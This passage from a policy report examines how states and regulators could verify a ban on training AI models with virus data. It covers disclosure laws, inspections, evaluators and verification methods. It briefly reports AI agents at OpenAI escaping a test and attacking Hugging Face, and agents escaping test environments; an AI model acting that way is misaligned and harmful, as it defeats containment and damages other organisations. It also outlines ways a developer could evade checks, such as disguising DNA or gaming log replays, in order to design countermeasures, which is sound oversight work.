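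Bilateral agreements have often protected a form of spying too. The database contains ten clauses that forbid a state to interfere with the other's satellites and similar surveillance, and seven bans on concealment, all of them in agreements between two parties. Governments that expect to watch each other anyway sometimes find it useful to agree on what they will leave in view. Satellites can show a new data centre and its power supply, but not what is on its disks.

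### What the United States and China have discussed

In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI, which the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments have not announced any inspections.

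When the United States and China agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, the White House statement did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Secrecy is therefore already a concern for a communication channel, which reveals far less than a visit by inspectors.

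Future US-China talks could cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to terrorists and other groups outside government control, a subject close to that of the biological treaty, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Exchanging test methods could help each country run better checks on its own developers, but it would not let either country check the other's developers.

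Later that month, Trump told leaders at a summit in Shenzhen that he opposed any global regulation of AI, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports. Back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for the technology. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he meant an arrangement between two governments without an international agency, which would fit the pattern in the Uppsala data. It is far too early to say whether either side would let the other check its compliance.

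Talks can also yield intelligence. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argue that discussing AI safety would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Chinese officials can presumably see this too, so they would have reason to assume that any American who proposed inspections hoped to learn more than whether a corpus contained virus genomes.

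### What rival states might accept

States have been most willing to allow access when inspectors are there to answer a narrow question and the state can control what else they see. The following table shows how these precedents might apply to the biological treaty.

| Form of access | What states have done before | What it might mean for training data |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring sites | The US and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their nuclear bases | Likely for large data centres |
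| Counting covered objects | The US and Russia allowed it under New START | Plausible for a search that returns only the number of matches |
| Inspectors living outside a site | The US and the Soviet Union allowed it for 13 years | Plausible for monitors at the entrance to a data centre, though they could not see the data |
| Managed access inside a site | Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accepted it, but none had requested a challenge inspection by 2025 | Possible if the developer's staff run the search and the inspectors watch |
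| Unrestricted access | Iraq accepted it after losing a war | Very unlikely |
| Seeing the design of a weapon | The US and Russia withheld it even while their warheads were being counted | Very unlikely for the recipe or the full corpus |

The United States has backed away from its own demands for unrestricted inspections. In the 1987 missile negotiations, it demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site at any time. When the Soviet Union unexpectedly agreed, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors could visit sensitive American sites, including those of defence contractors, and dropped the demand. The United States similarly changed its mind in the talks on chemical weapons. A government that proposes inspecting foreign AI developers should expect its own developers to ask what foreign inspectors will see in return.

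States that can't agree on inspections may still agree on rules they can check from a distance. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley recounts that both figures reflected how much doubt each government would accept, rather than a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections. Negotiators of the biological treaty might likewise agree on a rule for the largest training runs but none for the small ones, where virus data would be easiest to add.

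## What developers have accepted from regulators and evaluators

Rival states have not yet inspected each other's AI developers, but those developers have had to respond to regulators, and some have given outside evaluators access. These concessions are better evidence of what developers can tolerate than their arguments in court, where a company has a reason to exaggerate. But a company may comply with a demand that harms it if refusing would harm it more, so what each company risked or hoped to gain also matters.

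### What three companies published in California

AB 2013 poses little risk to developers because it has no penalty of its own and requires only a general summary of their training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each published one.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. OpenAI reports that it has used trillions of tokens and collected data since about 2018, but it names no dataset, supplier or website. It says only that its data may include copyrighted material and personal information.

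xAI published its summary while suing to block the law. It too names only broad groups, such as public internet data and material from third parties, according to Popular AI.

In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston considers Anthropic's disclosure the longest of the three and in many ways the most detailed, but he thinks it falls short of the law. The title refers to an AI detector that classified the whole text as machine-written. Anthropic gives the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens", which Johnston thinks is a huge underestimate, since Meta trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Anthropic refers readers to each model's documentation for the dates of collection, but he couldn't find them in the document for Claude Opus 4.7. He also found no mention of the printed books that Anthropic had bought and scanned.

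Anthropic has since been more forthcoming in Europe. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, part of it from "acquired physical texts". Anthropic had little to lose by disclosing this, because Judge Alsup had already described the book scanning in a public ruling.

Goodwin (2026) expected other developers to model their California summaries on those from OpenAI and Anthropic. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that the first filings omitted the details about particular datasets that companies regard as competitively sensitive. Rivals and verifiers would therefore learn almost nothing from them. Johnston notes that AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose whether the data include dangerous material, such as information about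 biological weapons.

### What the EU asks developers to reveal

The EU asks for two sets of information, one for the public and a fuller one for the AI Office. For the public summary, developers fill in the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025). They choose a size range for each type of data and name the large public datasets they used. They must also say whether they used licensed, crawled, user or synthetic data. For crawled data, large companies list the top 10% of website domains by amount of content taken.

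The confidential documentation has to cover where the data came from, how it was selected and cleaned, how many data points it contains, and how the developer looked for unsuitable sources and bias. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a code of practice that commits them to keeping old versions of this documentation for ten years after a model's release.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Act expressly allows officials to request access to the model and its source code for this evaluation, but it doesn't mention the training data. The AI Office could therefore learn a good deal about how a developer says it curates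 its data and still have no direct way to check that account against the data.

### How developers responded to enforcement

The duty to publish a summary began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. In March 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries to assess, mostly from developers of open models. Four passed, including those from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative, but Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. Blankvoort and colleagues rejected the idea that the task was too difficult for rich companies, because small teams had managed it.

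The leading companies published summaries as enforcement approached. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers and more than seven months after the model's release. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is dated 8 July, and Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 came out the same month. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated one day before the model's EU release. Some of this timing reflects new product releases, but that doesn't explain the late summary for GPT-5.2.

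By early December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers in Dublin, listed 80 summaries, including some from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. In a preliminary count, the lab also found 46 models that should have a summary but apparently lack one, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. A missing summary does not always break the law, because developers have until August 2027 to publish one for a model that was on the EU market before August 2025 (Maynard, *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*).

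The new summaries have more structure than the Californian ones, but they still leave out most of what a competitor would want.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | xAI, Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | None |
| Websites crawled | Categories, such as patent databases and legal resources | Categories, such as maths sites and technical documentation | Categories, such as research repositories and community sites |
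| Period of crawling | March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | January 2024 to June 2026 |
| Licensed from rightsholders | Answered "Other", citing "broad partnerships" | Yes, without names | Yes, without names |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and others it doesn't name | Types of model only | Grok and unnamed internal models |

None of the three companies lists the domains the template asks for. A publisher can't tell from these summaries whether a company took its articles, and a rival can't find an obscure source like the archive of repair manuals.

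The answers are also hard to check. OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but the crawling period in its EU summary begins in March 2013, before the company existed. The earlier date may cover pages that someone else collected. Readers learn little from the size range because it has no upper limit. Maynard found that Grok 4.5 was in the same range as an open model with only three billion parameters. He stresses that the figures are self-reported and unaudited.

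The AI Accountability Lab gave OpenAI and Anthropic a D+ for usefulness and xAI a C. Pleias, a French company that trains open models, earned an A+. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), its notes on Anthropic's summary, the lab complains that Anthropic names no dataset except Common Crawl and gives too little detail about what it crawled. These grades come from researchers who favour disclosure. The Commission, which is the regulator, has not announced whether summaries like these are good enough.

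The Commission soon used its powers, sending its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August, according to Mondaq. One set of requests covered safety and security. The other covered copyright and training data, and Mondaq reports that it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission asked these companies to provide summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law. A company could apparently avoid this first round by publishing a vague summary and talking to the regulator.

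The Commission did not at first name the companies that received its requests for information, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), published on 1 September. OpenAI and Anthropic later emerged as two of them, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. By November the largest companies had answered questions about how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the AI Office was analysing the replies. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

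Both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. But Virkkunen said the reports were incomplete and that her officials had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A developer's records can be incomplete even when it does not intend to deceive, which is also a problem for a custody regime.

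Companies seem to have published something because they could be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover. They have not yet published a list of the sites they crawled, and the Commission has not described any request for a training corpus.

### What Chinese inspectors can demand

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, set rules about what training data may contain and let officials inspect companies to enforce them. Under Article 19, a company must tell inspectors where its training data came from, its size and types, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. The company must also give inspectors the technical help and data they need. Everyone involved in an inspection must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

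In China, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The Financial Times reported that year that the regulator's reviews covered training data as well as chatbots' answers, and that ByteDance, Alibaba and the start-up Moonshot had all gone through them. These requirements do not apply to models that are not offered to the public in China.

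The tests for training data appear in TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. It became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document sets three numerical limits.

| Check | How much data | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | The document sets no sample size | The company must reject the source if more than 5% is illegal or harmful |
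| People reading a random sample of the whole corpus | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% must pass |
| Software checking a random sample of the whole corpus | At least 10% of the corpus | At least 98% must pass |

An item fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks, including content that undermines the state, discrimination, and breaches of commercial secrecy. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. The document also requires companies to keep something close to a custody log, with records of the data they collect themselves and contracts for the data they buy. They may not collect material whose owner has refused permission, for example through a website's opt-out file.

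These tests measure the overall quality of a corpus well. If 5% of the items were bad, a random sample of 4,000 would almost never reach a 96% pass rate. But a sample of that size would be useless for enforcing the biological treaty. If one document in a million were forbidden, the readers would have only a 0.4% chance of seeing a forbidden document.

The software check is much more promising. In the earlier example of a corpus with 39 forbidden documents among 3.87 billion, the chance that a 10% sample included at least one of the 39 would be

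$$1 - 0.9^{39} \approx 98\%$$

The software would still have to recognise the document. The corpus would also pass under the Chinese limit, which allows failures in up to 2% of the sample. In a corpus of this size, that could let through about 77 million bad documents. A treaty could use the same procedure but set the limit at zero.

The Chinese rules show that a government can make access to training data a condition of doing business. They are weaker evidence that the burden on developers is small, because a Chinese company can't easily sue its regulator as xAI sued California, and outsiders don't know how closely officials look at the data. Inspection has not stopped companies subject to the rules, including Alibaba and Moonshot, from releasing strong models. But the inspectors work for the companies' own government, so the companies' acceptance of them is little evidence that either the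 companies or the Chinese government would accept inspectors from the US government.

### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have offered some outsiders much closer access than regulators in California or the EU have asked for. In September 2026 both companies promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company for an extended period. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

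Despite these promises, both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), which relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that the evaluators' staff could take confidential information to rivals. By 8 October, one of these people said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

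The companies and evaluators were discussing two safeguards. Company employees would watch the evaluators at work, and an evaluator embedded at one company could not work inside another at the same time.

Arms-control treaties also let hosts escort inspectors, so the first safeguard is not unusual. But an employee might not report a problem freely in front of a colleague from the company's security team. The second safeguard would keep an evaluator from carrying information between two companies on the same day, but not from taking a job with a competitor a month later. It would also make it harder for one team to compare companies, and few people are qualified to do this work.

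Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

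These replies leave a lot of room for disagreement about what evaluators can publish. A contract that Reuters saw bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A person who knew of past dealings said that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to explain a risk. For example, if an evaluator found that a particular dataset had made a model dangerous, the dataset's name might be both the most important thing to report and a trade secret.

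The evaluators also depend on the companies for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for this access, even if nobody says so. In a public letter, evaluators have asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed it.

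In late September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed a voluntary one-page accord. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord does not explain how to carry out the reviews. When Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, the two companies had not yet agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report.

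Both companies could benefit from these arrangements because an outside assessment could reassure investors and governments. They are seeking valuations of around a trillion dollars or more while telling the public that their technology could be dangerous. A company can get that benefit even from an evaluator who sees only part of its work, so verifiers can't infer much from the promises until they know the terms.

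### The inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI then let two nonprofits investigate: METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They had noticed gaps in the data that OpenAI gave them, and they did not receive a more complete set of transcripts of the agents' actions until the last visit. Reuters does not report that OpenAI hid anything on purpose. But if the investigators had stopped after two days, they would have based their conclusions on incomplete records.

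OpenAI redacted information from the report before publication. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted. A verifier with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

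It is encouraging for a custody regime that OpenAI kept giving the inquiry's investigators more access to sensitive internal records when they showed that they needed it, even though the results were likely to embarrass the company. But OpenAI had a strong incentive to cooperate, since its agents had attacked another company and regulators were asking questions. A routine check of training data would not put a developer under the same pressure.

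METR and Redwood examined how AI agents behaved in one incident, but did not inspect the data OpenAI had used to train the models. The negotiations over embedded evaluators also concern assessments of models and their risks, and Reuters mentions no promise to open training data. The EU's latest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are about incidents too. Developers' willingness to let outsiders study a model's behaviour is therefore only indirect evidence that they would let anyone search its training data.

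### Accepted, resisted and untested

The European Commission is considering stronger demands. In a consultation that closed in November 2026, it asked for views on making AI developers keep records, undergo independent audits and disclose information in court, according to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026). The Commission stressed that it had not yet chosen among these options.

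| Form of exposure | Status | What developers have done, and why |
|---|---|---|
| General public summary | Accepted | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publish them in California and the EU, where they could otherwise face legal penalties |
| Confidential answers to a regulator | Accepted | The largest companies answered the EU's first questions, under the threat of fines |
| Training data details and samples for a domestic inspector | Accepted in China | Companies need approval to launch public services |
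| Search of a corpus by opponents' lawyers | Accepted under court supervision | OpenAI allowed it in copyright cases, on secured computers |
| Internal records of an incident | Accepted with redactions | OpenAI gave METR and Redwood transcripts after its agents attacked another company |
| Public list of crawled websites | Resisted | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give only categories, although the EU template asks for domains |
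| Evaluators' freedom to publish | Disputed | Anthropic wants to approve reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Embedded evaluators with access to training data | Untested | The companies have promised access for assessing models, not corpora |
| Complete custody log open to a verifier | Untested | The EU is only consulting on record-keeping and audits |
| Search of a whole corpus for forbidden data by a verifier | Untested | China's software check requires only a 10% sample |
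| Inspection by a rival state | Untested | The United States and China have agreed only to talk |

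## What a custody regime could demand

OpenAI published its European summaries as fines approached, and it opened internal records to investigators after its agents had attacked another company. In both cases, refusing would probably have harmed it more than the exposure did. A custody regime must likewise ensure that a party expects to lose less from exposure, after safeguards, than it gains from access to the market, avoiding penalties and knowing that the rules bind its rivals too.

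### When a company would accept

For a company, the condition is

$$\sum_i \Delta p_i L_i < \min(M, qF) + A$$

On the left, $L_i$ is the loss from each of the four costs, and $\Delta p_i$ is how much inspection raises the chance of suffering it. On the right, $M$ is the profit the company would give up by leaving the market, and $qF$ is the penalty for staying and refusing, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A company that refuses will choose the cheaper of these two, so only the smaller one counts. $A$ is the value of knowing that competitors follow the same rule.

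Suppose a company faces a $600 million fine for refusing an inspection, as in the earlier European example. If it sees a 50% chance of having to pay, and leaving the market would cost more, refusal has an expected cost of $300 million. Based on the earlier estimates, the expected loss from admitting the inspectors is up to $12.5 million from a leaked curation method, if the company loses what its rival gains, and $150 million from copyright claims. The company should admit the inspectors unless privacy and espionage risks add more than $137.5 million to that loss.

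If the chance of the fine were 25%, the company would do better to refuse inspection. But if the law kept inspection records out of copyright lawsuits, even a 5% chance of the fine could be enough to make allowing inspection the better choice. For a developer with many unlicensed works in its training data, limiting what plaintiffs can use may therefore encourage cooperation more than raising the fine would.

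Under the biological ban, $A$ is probably small for most companies, because a firm that sells chatbots loses little if a competitor trains on virus data. For a state, however, $A$ is the main reason to agree.

### When a state would accept

No regulator can fine a state, so a state admits inspectors mainly to learn whether its rival is complying. Let $V$ be the value of keeping the rival from training on the forbidden data, and $d$ the chance that inspections would prevent that training. Inspecting the rival is then worth about $dV$ to the state. A company loses little from a weak check because it doesn't rely on the result, but a state relies on the same kind of check that it submits to. If it insists on hiding more of its own data, its rival can hide more too, which lowers $d$ as well as the costs of being inspected.

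A state needs more assurance when a secret violation could do more harm. Harack and colleagues note that states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify compliance, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without verification, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. If governments come to fear a model trained on pandemic viruses, they will probably want verification closer to that of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

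A verifier should also search the data before training starts, or at least before the developer deploys the model. Harack and colleagues compare arms control to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Cooperation can last if each player can detect cheating and respond to it. But a developer can train a model in a few months and copy it in much less time, so an annual inspection might find a violation only after the model was in use.

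States may also gain something like market access. When Baker and colleagues wrote, the United States was restricting exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocked harmless uses along with military ones. They suggest that verifying how buyers use the chips could replace some of these broad bans and bring American companies more revenue. Access to chips might persuade a government to accept inspections that it would refuse if offered only a promise.

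Reciprocity discourages espionage, because a state that spies risks losing its own access to its rival's data centres. This matters because, according to Baker and colleagues, states have historically cared more about avoiding leaks that threaten security than about protecting trade secrets. Reciprocity also partly offsets the loss of trade secrets if each side's inspectors learn equally useful things. If one country's developers are well ahead, though, they will give away more than they learn.

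Inspecting Chinese developers too would not reduce the copyright and privacy risks of inspecting American ones. An American novelist could still sue an American developer, and a woman whose blog post is in the training data would gain no privacy from foreign inspectors reading other people's posts as well.

### A ladder of demands

A verifier can ask for much less than the whole corpus. This table lists six demands, from the least to the most intrusive.

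| Demand | What it proves | Main costs | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments only | The recorded data has not changed since a given date | Almost none | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to keep old versions of their EU documentation for ten years |
| Supply-chain records | Where the developer says it got its data | Copyright, trade secrets if a source is obscure, and espionage if suppliers are easy to hack | The EU and China can require them in confidence |
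| Membership queries | Whether a particular text is in the recorded data | Copyright, and trade secrets if inspectors can ask anything | OpenAI let newspapers' lawyers search its data during a lawsuit |
| Automated screening that returns a verdict | The recorded data contains nothing that the program recognises | Small for all four if both sides control the program | Anthropic joined a demonstration of the method, and China requires software checks of at least 10% of a corpus |
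| Random samples read by inspectors | Roughly how common each kind of material is | Trade secrets, privacy and espionage | China requires people to read at least 4,000 items, though they may work for the developer |
| Full access | Whatever inspectors can find and recognise in the recorded data | All four | OpenAI let authors' lawyers inspect its data on a secured computer |

Commitments and automated screening don't fit neatly into the five disclosure levels described earlier, because both let the verifier learn something about the data without receiving any of it.

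Supply-chain records are stronger evidence if the verifier can check them against something outside the developer's control. Baker and colleagues suggest tracing a random sample of documents to their origins. The developer could show where a document appears in a public dataset, ask a supplier to confirm a sale, or produce the program that generated a synthetic text. These origins can be corrupted, for example if someone helping the developer plants material in a public dataset before the developer downloads it. A verifier could accept only datasets too old for this trick to be practical, but the model would then miss recent information.

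Automated screening is the most promising check to demand under a ban on rare material, because software can search all the data while reporting very little of it. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined showed how organisations could inspect a program together and then run it on data that each kept private. Harack thinks developers and oversight bodies could use this approach at scale today, including to show that training data contains no dangerous knowledge. But he does not describe a search of a full training corpus, so the demonstration is better evidence that a company will accept the method than that it works on trillions of tokens.

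Baker and colleagues would limit the result of such a check to a few bits. A monthly yes-or-no verdict would reveal at most 12 bits a year. Even that could be too much if inspectors chose the questions freely and used the answers to narrow down the data mixture, so the two sides should agree on the question in advance and not change it.

The program must also recognise disguised material. If a developer replaced the four letters of DNA with four ordinary words, a search for genetic sequences would find nothing. Baker and colleagues propose comparing each token's frequency with its normal frequency in that kind of data, which would expose pages containing only four words. They also suggest measuring how well an existing model predicts the text, or having an AI model look for anything suspicious. These methods have weaknesses, and new kinds of synthetic data may look unusual even when they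 are legitimate. A verifier could store the evidence securely and check it again when the methods improve, which might deter a developer that could fool today's software.

### Why human sampling exposes much and detects little

A random sample sounds like a modest request. Suppose inspectors draw 1,000 documents from a corpus and sort them into web pages, code, academic papers and so on. If a source makes up a share $p$ of the documents and the inspectors read $n$ of them, their estimate will usually (95% of the time) fall within this distance of the true share:

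$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In a sample of 1,000 documents, the margin of error is largest, at 3.1 percentage points, for a source that makes up half the corpus. It is 1.6 points for a source that makes up 7%. A rival would find such estimates useful, although they would not reveal the filter rules or the order of training.

The same sample is almost useless for finding rare documents. If one document in a million is forbidden, the sample has only about a 0.1% chance of including one, by the formula given earlier. Raising that chance to 95% requires sampling about $3/f$ documents, where $f$ is the forbidden fraction, or 3 million in this case.

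| Documents read | Chance of finding material present at one in a million | Largest margin of error for a mixture share | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.1 points | 17 hours |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.3 points | 10 months for one person |
| 3 million | 95% | 0.06 points | 25 years for one person |

Inspectors who sampled enough documents to have a good chance of finding the forbidden material would therefore know the mixture almost exactly. In general, a sample large enough for a 95% chance of detection gives a margin of error of about $\sqrt{f/3}$, which shrinks as the forbidden fraction $f$ gets smaller. Larger samples also expose more personal information. If one document in 20 contained personal information, inspectors who read 3 million documents would see it in 150,000 of them.

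These calculations assume that inspectors draw documents from the complete corpus with equal probability, and that readers always recognise forbidden material and sort the rest correctly. Disguising forbidden material would lower the chance of detecting it but would not reduce what inspectors learn about everything else. The margins apply to shares of documents. To estimate shares of tokens, inspectors would also need the documents' lengths, and a few very long documents could make the estimate less precise.

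Inspectors are more likely to find forbidden documents if they know where to look. If all the forbidden documents are in a late training stage that contains 1% of the corpus, they make up one in 10,000 of the documents in that stage, and a sample of 30,000 documents from it gives a 95% chance of finding one. But a developer that expected inspectors to focus on that stage would hide the documents in the main stage.

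Human sampling works much better for rules about common material. Suppose a rule requires developers to license 90% of their documents, and one company has licensed only 80%. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly reveal the shortfall, if inspectors could tell which documents were licensed. Software should search for rare material. Harack adds that inspectors can't be made to forget what they have read, whereas both sides can inspect a program to make sure it keeps only what the task requires.

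### What cheaper demands leave unproven

A commitment fixes the recorded data, but it does not show that the record is complete or that the data is harmless. A virus genome's fingerprint looks no different from a novel's, and a developer could commit to a clean corpus and then train on something else. Supply-chain records have similar gaps, because a reputable supplier can deliver forbidden data and a developer can leave a supplier off the list. Membership queries and automated screening do examine the data itself, but only the portion they cover.

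In Training Witnesses, a system by Liu and Sharma, the developer logs every training step, which helps show whether the recorded data is what the model learned from. Liu and Sharma distinguish inclusion attacks, in which the developer trains on data it did not declare, from exclusion attacks, in which it falsely claims to have left something out. A verifier can check for inclusion attacks with the final model and the log, but also needs the training data to check for exclusion attacks. The biological ban depends on a claim of exclusion, so somebody, or a program the verifier trusts, must have access to the data.

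Even the first option is a large concession for a company that keeps its models private, because the verifier needs the model itself. The verifier also needs the model's state before training, which for a new model is little more than a set of random numbers. If the developer is retraining an existing model, however, that state is the finished earlier version, which would be very valuable to a spy.

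The system searches for documents by fingerprinting every run of a fixed number of tokens, so it can find an exact passage but not a paraphrase. A verifier looking for genetic data would also need to search for both of DNA's complementary strands, because either can represent the same information, with different letters in each position.

Rare violations are a problem for this method too. In their main tests, Liu and Sharma replayed 1% of training steps to check the log, and they caught almost every attack that used enough data to do serious harm to a model. A ban has to catch much smaller amounts. Suppose a developer slips 39 undeclared documents into 39 different steps, and a replay always exposes a false step. The chance of catching at least one is

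$$1-0.99^{39} \approx 32\%$$

If the developer puts all 39 documents into a single step, the chance is 1%. Replaying 10% of the steps would raise these figures to 98% and 10% but take more computing.

A dishonest developer could also restart its training run until the random replays missed the false steps. Liu and Sharma prevent this by registering each attempt and counting an abandoned run as a failure. A regulator would need a similar rule requiring developers to register every large run before it began. The rule would also need an exception for genuine crashes, and the regulator would need some way to confirm them.

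The log can reveal part of the data mixture. Liu and Sharma have built a public website for certified training runs. It compares the fingerprints in each log with known collections of text and shows what percentage of the data came from each collection. This helps researchers compare models fairly, but it would also help a rival. A custody regime should keep such logs confidential and let the verifier see only the answer to an agreed question.

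A log also can't reveal a training run that nobody recorded, and even a small error in accounting for a developer's computing could hide one. Suppose inspectors can account for 99% of the computing needed to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens. The missing 1% is enough to train the same model on another 60 billion tokens. With one token per genetic letter, that would cover about two million coronavirus genomes.

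Some tools can reduce some of the risks to developers without closing all these gaps. Confidential computing reduces the risks to trade secrets and privacy because the verifier receives only the result of a search. Zero-knowledge proofs reduce the same risks by showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An independent custodian who holds one of two keys to the stored data reduces the risk of espionage, because a spy in the verifier's office could not open the data alone.

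Zero-knowledge proofs can also prove less than a ban requires. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) gives evidence that a model learned from an approved dataset, but it avoids the expense of proving every training step, so a model could pass and still have learned from other data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs that cover each step and can enforce a quota for each data source, but its method applies to small adjustments to a public model, not to training a large one from the beginning.

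### Terms for a domestic regulator

A domestic regulator enforcing the biological ban could offer developers the following terms.

| Term | Cost it answers |
|---|---|
| The developer commits to its data before each training stage, adding secret random numbers, and keeps a detailed history only of biological data | Trade secrets and copyright |
| The regulator's program searches the entire corpus on the developer's machines and returns a verdict | Trade secrets and privacy |
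| If there is a match, inspectors read only the matching passage, with personal details hidden | Privacy |
| Copyright plaintiffs cannot use the inspection records, but can still demand records that the developer would have kept anyway | Copyright |
| Inspectors face prosecution for leaks, and must wait two years, on full pay, before joining a competitor | Trade secrets |
| The stored data stays with the developer, and an independent custodian holds one of its two keys | Espionage |

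The regulator could bar a company from selling large models unless it accepted these terms. A company that declined would lose its market, which for a large developer is likely to be worth far more than avoiding the remaining risks. Inspectors should have no right to demand the mixture shares, the examples used to build quality filters or the records of failed experiments, because the regulator would not need them.

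Inspectors would still need a way to investigate suspicious results. The law could let them ask a judge for wider access if the program found forbidden data or the log did not match the training run. Developers could not then count on the program being the only check, though honest ones would rarely face such a request. Employees could also report hidden datasets confidentially.

A serious weakness of the terms is that they cover only companies that train large models. Anyone with an open model and a few machines could train it further on virus data, much as researchers did with Evo 2. The regime could therefore burden the companies least likely to break the ban while missing the people most likely to. Better inspections can't solve this, so lawmakers would also have to restrict access to the dangerous data. Inspecting large developers would be worth the cost only if their models could do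 much more with that data than an open model could.

### Terms for rival states

Two rival states would need stricter limits on what each other's inspectors see.

| Term | Cost it answers |
|---|---|
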